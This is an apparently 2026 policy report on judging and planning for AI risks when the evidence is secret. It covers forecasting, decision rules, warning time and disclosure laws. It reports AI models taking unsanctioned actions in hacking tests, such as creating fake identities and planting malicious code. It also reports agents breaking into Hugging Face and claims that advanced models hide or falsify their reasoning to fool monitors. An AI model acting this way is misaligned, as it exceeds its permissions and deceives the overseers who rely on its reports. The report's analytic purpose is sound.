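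External tests can address that second point. The UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported in August that these included attempts to create fake identities online and to put malicious code into an open-source project. Two of the 19 actions involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the others came from Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

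These results bear only indirectly on the April warning, because they show what a later model did without permission, whereas Anthropic's claim was about how well Mythos Preview could hack. A forecaster might give them a likelihood ratio of 3 for the April claim, compared with 8 for a direct test of Mythos Preview's hacking. A ratio of 3 would raise the forecaster's probability from 18% to 40%. Outsiders had stronger evidence by then for the broader claim that AI models of 2026 could break into real systems, because OpenAI's agents had done so at Hugging Face in July.

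### Two dozen unnamed sources

The warning that Mills reported on 24 November came instead from staff and others close to the companies who disagreed with the companies' actions. More than two dozen sources told her that many employees no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, and others wanted their companies to stop training new models. Other outlets soon published articles on the story, including Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* and the IBTimes UK article mentioned at the start of this report. Both relied on Axios, so a forecaster should count all three as one report.

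Mills named none of the sources, so readers cannot tell how many had seen test results and how many had heard about them from colleagues. This matters because if each of 24 sources had independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, their combined evidence would favour the claim by about 17,000 to 1. If all of them had heard about the same internal test, they would add little to the evidence from one well-placed source.

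The number of sources is also weak evidence of how common the fear is. Suppose the two companies employ 8,000 people and 1% of them are this worried (both figures are invented). Those 80 people could easily include two dozen sources, and worried staff have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented colleagues do.

The companies' replies make the story somewhat more likely to be true. OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed work on a recent model to improve security. Neither company disputed that it had stronger models than it sold, though a company has good reason to deny a damaging story that is plainly false.

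An outsider can also look for other evidence on each claim in the report. The claim that the unreleased models are much more capable has some public support. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, and an OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other mathematical results. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it.

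The more alarming claim is that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Outsiders cannot check this without access to the models or to records of their behaviour. It is not implausible, since OpenAI disclosed in September that some of its models hid errors. But hiding an error falls some way short of systematically deceiving a monitor, and a forecaster should be less confident about this claim than about the mathematics.

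### Why secret information seems better than it is

People who hear that a warning rests on secret evidence may also give it too much weight. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) tested this in *The Secrecy Heuristic* with three experiments on US foreign policy. In one, people making recommendations about foreign political candidates weighed secret information more heavily than public information. In another, people judged documents supposedly from the State Department and the National Security Council to be of higher quality when told they were secret.

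Psychologists reported in The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* that people rated identical information as more accurate and reliable when it was labelled secret. People also thought national security decisions were wiser when officials had based them on information labelled secret.

Preferring secret information can be reasonable. Governments often classify a report because it contains something that rivals do not know. But readers make a mistake if they give the report extra weight for being classified after they have assessed its contents. If the contents justify a likelihood ratio of 2 and the reader uses 4 because the report is classified, a prior of 10% rises to 31% instead of 18%.

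This may be one reason the analysts in the IARPA comparison did not do better, although nobody has shown it. They may have relied on classified reports when a newspaper was more informative. The experiments did not measure forecasting accuracy, and the participants could read the documents. Someone who hears only a company's conclusion has even less to judge by, and might overrate the hidden evidence or dismiss it.

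An agency could test whether a classification label affects its analysts' forecasts by giving some of them the same report without the label and comparing the results. Similarly, an outsider can ask whether a company's warning would be convincing if a university laboratory had made it on the same published evidence.

### What forecasting scores measure

Forecasting records are one way to decide whom to trust. But organisers can only score a forecast against an answer that everyone can see, so when the evidence about a risk is secret, they usually have to ask forecasters about a public announcement instead.

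The survey that asked about AI revenue shows what happens. It had 421 participants, and four of its questions were about whether OpenAI would raise the official risk level of its models during 2025. The levels came from the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for handling catastrophic risks. In its review, Epoch AI gives these results:

| Risk | Change in question | Median forecast | Outcome |
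|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI removed the category |
| Acting autonomously | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

OpenAI ran the tests, set the thresholds and announced the levels, so a forecaster had to predict the company's decisions as well as its models' abilities. On the three settled questions, the median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.52, slightly worse than the 0.50 for forecasting 50% every time. If the persuasion category had not been removed from the framework, the score would have been 0.47 if OpenAI had left its level unchanged and 0.57 if OpenAI had raised it.

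Forecasters also underestimated how willing companies were to publish high scores. On Cybench, a test of professional hacking tasks, the median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 was 62%, and the actual figure was 82%. Epoch AI thinks the forecast was too low mainly because many participants expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, which might attract scrutiny, and because people did not extend the existing trend. It thinks a similar mistake about companies' willingness to publish may explain a small part of the low forecast for chemical and biological weapons.

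The probability of an announcement has two parts:

P(announcement) = P(risk is severe) × P(announcement if severe) + P(risk is not severe) × P(announcement if not severe)

Two people can make the same forecast while disagreeing widely about the danger. In an invented example, Anna thinks there is an 80% chance that a model is dangerous, and a 25% chance that its developer would admit the danger if it existed. Ben thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, and that the developer would certainly admit it. Both assume the developer would never announce a danger that didn't exist. They therefore both forecast a 20% chance of an announcement, and their forecasts will get the same score whatever happens. A planner who reads the 20% as the chance of danger will adopt Ben's estimate without learning of Anna's.

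They should also draw different conclusions if no announcement comes. Ben can be sure that the model is not dangerous, but Anna's probability of danger falls only from 80% to 75%.

Organisers can separate a forecaster's view of the risk from their view of whether it will be announced by asking for the probability that the risk is severe, and the probability of an announcement if it is and if it isn't. They can score the announcement forecast soon, but they can't score the risk forecast until the hidden evidence comes out, if it ever does.

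The cases that become public may be a misleading sample. Suppose five of ten secret projects are dangerous. Accidents expose four of the dangerous ones, and an archive shows that one of the others was safe. Nobody learns about the remaining five. Four of the five known projects were dangerous, so a forecaster who said 80% every time will seem perfectly calibrated, although the true figure was 50%. To avoid rewarding pessimism, organisers could choose projects at random before anyone knows how they turned out, and score the forecasts only after the government or company has opened its files on all of them.

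## Planning when the true level of risk is hidden

A planner has to decide now whether to pay for protection against a hidden danger, though it may take years to find out whether a forecast about it was right. In an invented example, a health ministry runs a data portal, and an AI company has published nothing about whether its newest agent can break into such systems. If the agent can, the risk is severe and the ministry expects to lose $100 million. New defences would cost $10 million and prevent $80 million of that loss.

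| | Loss if the risk is severe | Loss if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 |
| Buy the defences | 10 + 20 = 30 | 10 |

If *p* is the probability that the risk is severe, the ministry expects to lose 100*p* if it does nothing and 10 + 20*p* if it buys the defences. The two are equal when *p* is 0.125, so the defences are worth buying if *p* is higher.

A ministry that ignores the company's silence keeps its prior of 0.10 and does nothing, since its expected loss is 10 without the defences and 12 with them. If it knows that the company tests thoroughly and publishes mostly good news, it should raise its estimate to 0.27 and buy the defences, which lower its expected loss from 27 to 15.4. Ignoring the silence therefore raises its expected loss by 11.6. The mistake changes the ministry's decision only because the threshold for buying the defences lies between 0.10 and 0.27. If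 the defences cost 40, the threshold would be 0.5, and the ministry would be right to do nothing in either case.

### What it is worth to find out

The *value of information* is how much a planner's expected loss would fall if the planner knew the hidden fact before deciding. A ministry that knew the truth would buy the defences only if the risk was severe, so it would lose 30 in that case and nothing otherwise. Its expected loss would be 30*p*, where *p* is the probability that the risk is severe.

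| | *p* = 0.10 | *p* = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice without the information | Do nothing | Buy |
| Expected loss without the information | 10 | 15.4 |
| Expected loss with the information | 3 | 8.1 |
| Value of information | 7 | 7.3 |

The two values are almost the same, but for opposite reasons. At 0.10, the information might stop the ministry from leaving a severe risk alone, which would save 70 with a probability of 0.10. At 0.27, it might stop the ministry from buying defences it doesn't need, which would save 10 with a probability of 0.73.

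In either case, the ministry should be willing to pay up to about 7 for an inspection that is certain to find the truth, which is 70% of the price of the defences. If 20 ministries face the same decision, one published inspection could be worth 140 to them together, but none should pay more than about 7 for it alone, so they would do better to share the cost.

A less reliable inspection, such as one that raises a false alarm 10% of the time, is worth less, especially to a planner who is already worried.

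| Chance of detecting a severe risk | Value at *p* = 0.10 | Value at *p* = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, with no false alarms | 7 | 7.3 |
| 80% | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| 60% | 3.3 | 0 |

The last value is zero because the ministry would buy the defences whatever the inspection found. Even a clean result from such a weak inspection would leave the probability of a severe risk at 14%, above the threshold.

Misreading silence also makes an inspection look less valuable than it is. The ministry that keeps its probability at 0.10 values perfect information at 7. But if the correct probability is 0.27, doing nothing has an expected loss of 27, and perfect information would cut this to 8.1. The ministry would turn down an inspection priced at 10 when it was worth 18.9.

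### Planning without a single probability

The figure of 0.27 depends on guesses about how much the company tests and how selectively it publishes. Some planners would rather not base a decision on one such number.

*Minimax regret*, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, does not use probabilities. The planner chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much more the planner loses than it would have lost with the best choice. If the ministry does nothing and the risk is severe, it loses 100 when it could have lost 30, so its regret is 70. If it buys the defences and the risk is not severe, its regret is 10. The ministry therefore buys the defences.

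That answer would be the same if the chance of a severe risk were one in a million. A more sensible version of minimax regret uses a range of probabilities. For this decision, a ministry following it buys if the midpoint of its range is above 0.125. It would do nothing with a range of 0.02 to 0.20, but would buy with a range of 0.02 to 0.30.

The planner can use the limit on what silence can reveal to set a range for the risk. If there is a 0.2 chance that the company knows the answer, the risk is at most 0.12, and the ministry can decide not to buy without knowing why the company is silent. If the chance is 0.8, the range runs from 0.02 to 0.36, and buying minimises the maximum regret.

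In *robust decision making*, a method Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, analysts test a plan on a computer against thousands of combinations of assumptions to find the conditions under which it would fail. They then revise the plan to cope with the combinations that cause the worst results. They want a plan that does acceptably well under most assumptions, even if it isn't the best under any of them.

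For example, the ministry could pay 3 now to design the defences and train staff, then pay 8 more to finish the defences if a warning sign appears in time. The table gives expected losses, assuming no false alarms.

| Probability of severe risk | Do nothing | Buy now | Staged plan, if a severe risk gives a timely sign 80% of the time | Staged plan, if it does so 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
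| 0.02 | 2 | 10.4 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 12 | 7.2 | 11.6 |
| 0.27 | 27 | 15.4 | 14.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.36 | 36 | 17.2 | 18.3 | 33.8 |

When the sign is reliable, the staged plan is the best choice or within 2 of the best at every probability in the table. When the sign is unreliable, the plan does badly at the higher probabilities. The ministry should therefore worry less about the exact probability of a severe risk and more about whether the sign would reliably warn of it.

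### Separating ignorance from chance

A planner can also ask experts for more than a probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains why with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. They could reasonably estimate the chance of rolling a star as one in three, the share of stars among the visible sides. But depending on the hidden sides, the true chance could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six.

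Lohn calls the guaranteed part *Belief*, the strength of the evidence for a claim. *Plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. For the star, Belief is 1/6 and Plausibility is 4/6, and the gap between them is ignorance. An expert's view consists of three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability of a catastrophe by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two.

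Very different views can produce the same probability. In a study that Lohn cites, a group of people concerned about AI put the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe at 0.25. They might have meant 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance, or 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance. At 0.25, the ministry would buy the defences in either case, but the difference matters if it is considering an inspection. An inspection can reduce ignorance about what a company has found, but not chance, such as whether an attacker happens to pick this ministry.

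Lohn also shows how much the unstated part matters when a planner combines opinions. Two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. The last column applies the ministry's threshold of 0.125 to his results:

| What the experts think about the remaining 85% and 80% | Belief | Plausibility | What the ministry would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know | 0.32 | 1 | Buy |
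| They are certain there will be no catastrophe, and the planner discards the conflict between them | 0.042 | 0.042 | Do nothing |
| The same, but the planner treats the conflict as ignorance | 0.03 | 0.32 | Unclear |

Lohn therefore recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He acknowledges that the methods for combining answers can give strange and varied results, and that the experts are still trying to quantify the unknowable. His tools also don't determine what a planner should do when the threshold falls between Belief and Plausibility, as in the last row. In that case, an inspection is the natural next step if one is available at a reasonable price.

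### The objection to planning for the worst

Lohn expects that great ignorance about AI could produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and therefore lead to more aggressive policy. Critics of worst-case planning would see that as a fault. Almost any disaster is plausible if nobody has evidence against it, and protecting against all of them would be ruinous. Suppose there are 50 unrelated risks like the ministry's, each with a 2% chance of being severe. Protecting against all of them would cost 500 and prevent an average loss of 80. A planner who applied minimax regret to each risk, without using probabilities, would buy protection against all 50.

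Some measures also require far more than money. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* accepts that people could misuse AI, but notes that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That effort could at least focus on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain.

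Worst-case planning also rewards exaggeration. If the ministry buys defences whenever someone describes a frightening possibility, a security company can win sales just by describing one. The US Air Force similarly stood to gain from claims of a missile gap that did not exist.

Defenders of minimax regret can reply that it takes account of wasted spending as well as losses from disaster. If the ministry's defences cost 60 instead of 10, a planner who cared only about the worst possible loss would still buy them, because that loss would be 80 with them and 100 without. A planner using minimax regret would reject them, since the regret would be 60 from buying them needlessly and only 20 from going without. Using a range of probabilities also prevents the absurd result with the 50 risks. If the range for each is 0 to 4%, the midpoint is 2%, well below 12.5%, and the planner buys nothing.

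Exaggeration is harder to guard against, because someone has to choose the top of the range, and an interested party can inflate it just as it could inflate a single probability. A planner can reduce the reward for exaggerating by responding to a warning with an inspection or a cheap first stage, and taking the full measure only if the evidence holds up. A security company would gain much less from a false alarm that led to an inspection costing 3 than from one that led to a sale worth 10.

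### Warning time

A planner may make the right decision too late. *Warning time* is the interval between the disclosure of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses a similar idea, the *adaptation buffer*, defined in The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* as the time between the first demonstration of an AI capability and wide access to it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that using these buffers well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop capabilities from spreading. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also urges more attention to adaptation, as a complement to controls on the technology itself.

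AI capabilities often become widely available through *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. If defenders need six months to prepare and have only those four, the developer of the closed model would have to disclose its dangerous capability two months before releasing the model.

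Newer figures for hacking allow slightly more time:

| Estimate | How far open-weight models trail | Latest disclosure that leaves six months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, May 2026 | 4 months | 2 months before release |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Between 2 months before release and 1 month after |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Between release and 1 month after |

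The July estimate comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The October estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's figures suggest that open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. But CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found the opposite for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It was about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as long as public tests indicate.

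A planner should therefore not rely on an average. If gaps of four, five, six and seven months are equally likely, disclosure on the day of release leaves at least six months to prepare only half the time. Disclosure two months earlier leaves at least that long in all four cases.

Anthropic tried to create warning time by restricting the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that the organisations with access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Defenders had about four months before Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability Fasano and colleagues consider similar to that of Mythos. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* dates the launch to August, after a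 two-week delay for safety testing. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%.

We can estimate only roughly what they gained in that time. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian news article, reproduces a post about a study of 13 large US firms that received Mythos Preview. These firms disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected from a comparison with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not use it, but only about 40% more than expected from a comparison with 26 large firms outside China. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, and the study counted disclosed flaws whether or not users had fixed them.

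Disclosure can also shorten the time defenders have to respond, because a published fix can reveal the flaw to attackers. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 used published security fixes for the Firefox browser to work out how to attack it before users had received the update. This worked for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore need to receive fixes before attackers can see them.

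Developers also cannot warn others about a dangerous capability before they find it. If a company discovers one a month before a planned release, it can give two months' notice only by delaying the release or limiting who gets the model. If it keeps the model for internal use, outsiders may get no warning until an open-weight model with the same capability appears.

### Plans that wait for a trigger

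The ministry's staged plan depends on a *trigger*, an observable event after which a planner takes a step agreed in advance. Triggers save money when the danger may never arrive, and they make it harder to postpone a decision indefinitely.

A public test result worked somewhat like a trigger in December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes AISI's tests of AI models on a simulated company network with strong defences. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, gained administrative control in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

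The result justified a review, but a ministry might have struggled to decide whether it also justified the full defences. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models an easier start. A useful trigger therefore has to specify the test conditions as well as the score. It also has to come early enough for defenders to prepare. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by early September, three months before the result. If open-weight models are six or seven months behind, defenders had only three or four months left before those models matched it.

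Triggers fail most easily when whoever holds the information also controls them. A company can avoid a test, stop just short of a threshold or change the categories, as OpenAI did when it dropped persuasion from its risk framework. At a probability of 0.27, the ministry's staged plan is better than buying immediately only if a severe risk has at least a 75% chance of producing a timely sign. If the ministry instead waits for the company to admit the danger, and the chance of an admission is 8%, the expected loss is 28.4, which is higher than if it did nothing.

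Several triggers are safer than one if they come from different sources. Three independent triggers, each with a 40% chance of being met in time, give a 78% chance that at least one will be. If all three depend on the same company announcement, the chance is still 40%. The ministry might base its triggers on tests by a government institute, reports from victims of attacks and tests of open-weight models.

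The signs that are hardest to conceal tend to appear last. No developer can hide what an open-weight model can do once anyone can download it, but by then no warning time is left. Earlier signs give planners more time but are usually easier to hide, so planners have to weigh how early a sign appears against how hard it is to conceal.

### When a government prefers not to know

*Strategic Obscurity in the Forecasting of Disasters* (Aoyagi, 2012) shows why a government might not want the best possible forecast of a disaster, even if a perfect forecast cost nothing. In the paper's model, the government chooses how accurate its forecasting will be, and the public can see that choice. The government then receives a forecast and advises the public whether to prepare. Both can take precautions, which are useful only if the disaster happens, and the public has little reason to take its own if the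 government will act.

Invented numbers for a flood with a 10% chance illustrate the problem:

- The government can build barriers for 40. If the flood comes, they save it 60, whether or not households prepare.
- Households can prepare for 10. If the flood comes, this saves them 60 without barriers but only 5 with them.
- If households prepare and the flood comes, the government also saves 50 on rescue and repairs.

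With a perfect forecast, the government builds the barriers whenever a flood is coming. Households know this, so they do nothing. The government's average gain is 10% of (60 − 40), or 2.

Now suppose the forecast is right slightly less than 95% of the time. Because floods are rare, a flood warning then means the chance of a flood is just under two thirds. The barriers would save the government less than 40 on average, so it doesn't build them. Households can see that it won't, so they prepare. The government's average gain rises to about 4.7. Without any forecast, households would consider a 10% chance too low to prepare for, and the government would gain nothing.

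The best forecast for the government is the most accurate one that still lets it leave precautions to others. Aoyagi proves that such a forecast is better for the government than a perfect one if the public's precautions are worth more than twice the net benefit of its own. In the example, the ratio is 50 to 20.

In this model, a law forcing the government to publish its forecasts would not help, because the government can publish everything it knows and still gain from having learned less. The underlying problem is that it cannot credibly promise to leave the barriers unbuilt. If it could, it would gain 5 with a perfect forecast and have no reason to want a worse one.

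Aoyagi's model is theoretical and assumes that the public understands exactly how good the forecast is. But it gives planners a reason to ask who would have to pay if the risk turned out to be real. An agency that would have to pay for a rescue may have reason to leave a risk poorly measured, even if it is honest about every measurement it makes.

### Treating silence as the unfavourable case

Planners can also make staying silent less attractive to people who hold information about a risk. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described a way to do this in a 1989 article on contract law, *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*. When a contract leaves something out, courts apply a default rule, often the one most people would have agreed to. They pointed out that a court can instead choose a *penalty default*, a rule that one side would dislike, to give that side a reason to speak up.

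Their best-known example is an English case from 1854, *Hadley v Baxendale*. A mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering a broken shaft for replacement, and the court refused to make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits, which the carrier could not have foreseen. Under the rule from that case, a customer who would suffer unusually large losses from a delay has to tell the carrier beforehand to be compensated for them. The carrier can then take more care or charge more.

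The ministry could apply the same idea by buying the defences unless the company proves that its agent cannot break in. Suppose it adopts this rule at the start, when the probability of a severe risk is 0.10. The ministry always buys if the risk is severe. If the risk is not severe, the company that tests thoroughly provides the proof 72% of the time.

| Rule | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 |
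| Buy unless the company proves safety, if it has hardly tested | 10.4 |
| Buy unless the company proves safety, if it tests thoroughly | 5.5 |
| Buy unless the company proves safety, if every safe company does so | 3 |

The last figure is the same as it would be with perfect information. To get closer to it, the ministry has to penalize the company for staying silent, for example by blocking its agents from government networks until it provides the proof. A safe company then has more reason to test and publish the result.

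A penalty default works badly when a safe company cannot prove that it is safe. Iraq could not prove in 2002 that it had no hidden weapons, and treating this lack of proof as guilt contributed to a war. A penalty default for AI would therefore need to specify a test that a safe system can pass at a reasonable cost. The test must also be strict, because a company that can choose its own test will tend to choose the weakest one that qualifies.

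A company can comply with a duty to report bad news by never looking for the problem. Under a penalty default, though, a silent company faces the same restriction whether it is hiding a bad result or never ran the test, so the ministry doesn't have to work out which.

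## Ways to disclose part of the evidence

A ministry can ask a company to prove that its AI agent is safe, but a full proof may contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. Evidence about pathogens and nuclear warheads raises the same problem. The people who hold such evidence can still share it in limited ways. They can show it to a regulator or an auditor, publish totals instead of individual cases, wait until the details are harmless, or prove a single fact and keep the rest secret. An outside forecaster can learn a good deal from some of these arrangements and almost nothing from others.

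### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. It did not spread easily from person to person. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made altered versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

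In December 2011 an expert board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the main findings without the details needed to repeat the work. The argument for withholding the details was that an attacker might use them to start a pandemic, and that they could not be withdrawn once published. In Bostrom's terms, the board was trying to contain a data hazard. It was too late to contain the idea, because Fouchier had already described his result at a conference and newspapers were reporting it.

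Opponents replied that health laboratories needed the list of mutations to recognise a dangerous strain in samples from birds. The board had wanted these laboratories to receive the details privately, but there was no system for deciding who qualified or for keeping the details secret among so many people and countries. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. In March the board looked at revised papers, one of which made clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. It then backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both had appeared in full by the end of June.

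This helped forecasters assess the risk from wild strains. In the same issue of *Science* as Fouchier's paper, Russell and colleagues compared the mutations with those in viruses collected from the wild. As few as five mutations might be enough for the virus to spread through the air between mammals, and two of the five were already common, so some wild strains might need only three more. Outsiders could not have made that comparison from redacted papers.

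No known attack has used the papers, but this is weak evidence that publishing them was safe. After 14 years without an attack, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.2 attacks a year. The strongest argument for the six who voted against full publication is that the board could have released the details later but could not withdraw them once they were published. The board's original plan, to publish only part of the evidence, failed mainly because nobody had set up a trusted group to receive the rest. Recent AI laws give that role to regulators.

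### Reports that only a regulator sees

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. They send other evidence to the state confidentially, including reports of "critical safety incidents" and regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

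New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar reporting rules in New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). Companies can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
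| Evidence about internal use | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | A description of how the developer uses the model, including to develop other models |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| Incident totals for the public | Yearly, from January 2027 | Yearly, from January 2028 | None required |

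Both states require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also exempt the confidential reports from public records laws, so a journalist cannot use those laws to obtain them.

The deadlines matter to regulators but make little difference to outside forecasters. If a qualifying incident happens in California in February 2027, the state will know by March, but the public may have to wait for the total published in 2028. New York's earlier deadline, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls a marked departure from California's law, may still change what developers do. New York's reporting period also starts once the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, which leaves less room to wait until it is "confident", the standard OpenAI described in October.

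The definition of an incident limits what regulators learn. In California, three of the four kinds involve actual harm. They are:

- theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury
- loss of control that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage

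The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases catastrophic risk.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California said that the incident did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The state's first annual report could therefore show a total of zero even if AI agents had broken into several organisations that year. A zero should barely change a forecaster's estimate of how many break-ins occurred.

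*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked for a stricter law in August. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the proposal, which would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. Such monitoring would make it more likely that evidence exists. KQED reported that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. A duty to report known incidents would therefore not have produced an earlier warning.

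The published frameworks are more useful to outsiders than the confidential reports, because anyone can compare a company's promises with its behaviour without secret evidence. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, did this with OpenAI's framework. It alleged that the company had released a model that reached the "high" risk level for hacking, without the safeguards the framework required (Fortune, 2026).

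There is no equivalent federal law. Merken and Scarcella's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026) explained in September that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the behaviour also causes a data breach, affects investors or triggers another existing rule. One bill in Congress would require reports of dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Another, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would set transparency requirements for how developers build, train and deploy models, according to the office of one of its sponsors, Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026). But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of the most advanced AI. If an equivalent federal rule is adopted, both state laws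 would let developers report under it instead, though New York would still require copies.

### What the public loses when disclosure is private

When an operator has a duty to report bad news, its silence can reassure outsiders. A regulator's silence can reassure them in the same way, but only if they know how much the regulator hears. If the regulator receives few of the companies' reports, its silence should barely change the forecast.

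*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. It says California will have to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. The government might then learn much more without any new information reaching outsiders.

Outsiders would lose information if companies started giving only regulators what they used to publish. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour disclosure "behind closed doors". Its researchers reviewed more than 150 documents on 13 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek (listed in Smith, *Report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026). They found that the public knows more than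 ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but does not know how often harms and serious incidents occur.

Partnership on AI judged that the leading organisations had made moderate progress since 2025 on reporting incidents and policy violations, and that the rest had made limited progress. Companies voluntarily report some security incidents but often overlook broader harms to users and society. This roughly fits their motives, since reporting an attack helps other companies defend themselves and casts the reporting company as a victim, whereas reporting harm to users invites blame.

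### Reporting on models used inside the company

The laws require summaries of the risks from internal use but do not specify which facts to include. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) proposes a list. It focuses on internally deployed models that do sensitive work such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's systems, whether or not customers can use them too. A misaligned model in such a role could sabotage safety research or corrupt its successors' training data.

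| Subject | Examples of what developers would disclose | Main risks of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skills; the share of internal computing that goes to these models | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may speed up their own work |
| Use | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction | Rivals learn private methods; the company attracts scrutiny |
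| Safety measures | How the company monitors the models and tries to defeat its own safeguards | Attackers or misaligned models learn how to evade the safeguards |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; how many employees have access | Weak practices embarrass the company, which may then avoid examining them |

Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of these risks by publishing brief summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. Publishing how a company trains a model to behave well seldom helps an attacker, but describing its monitoring system might. Charnock and colleagues admit that private disclosure cannot protect a company from a regulator that dislikes what it reads. They also mention the risk that a company might use a rival's weaker practices as an excuse not to improve its own.

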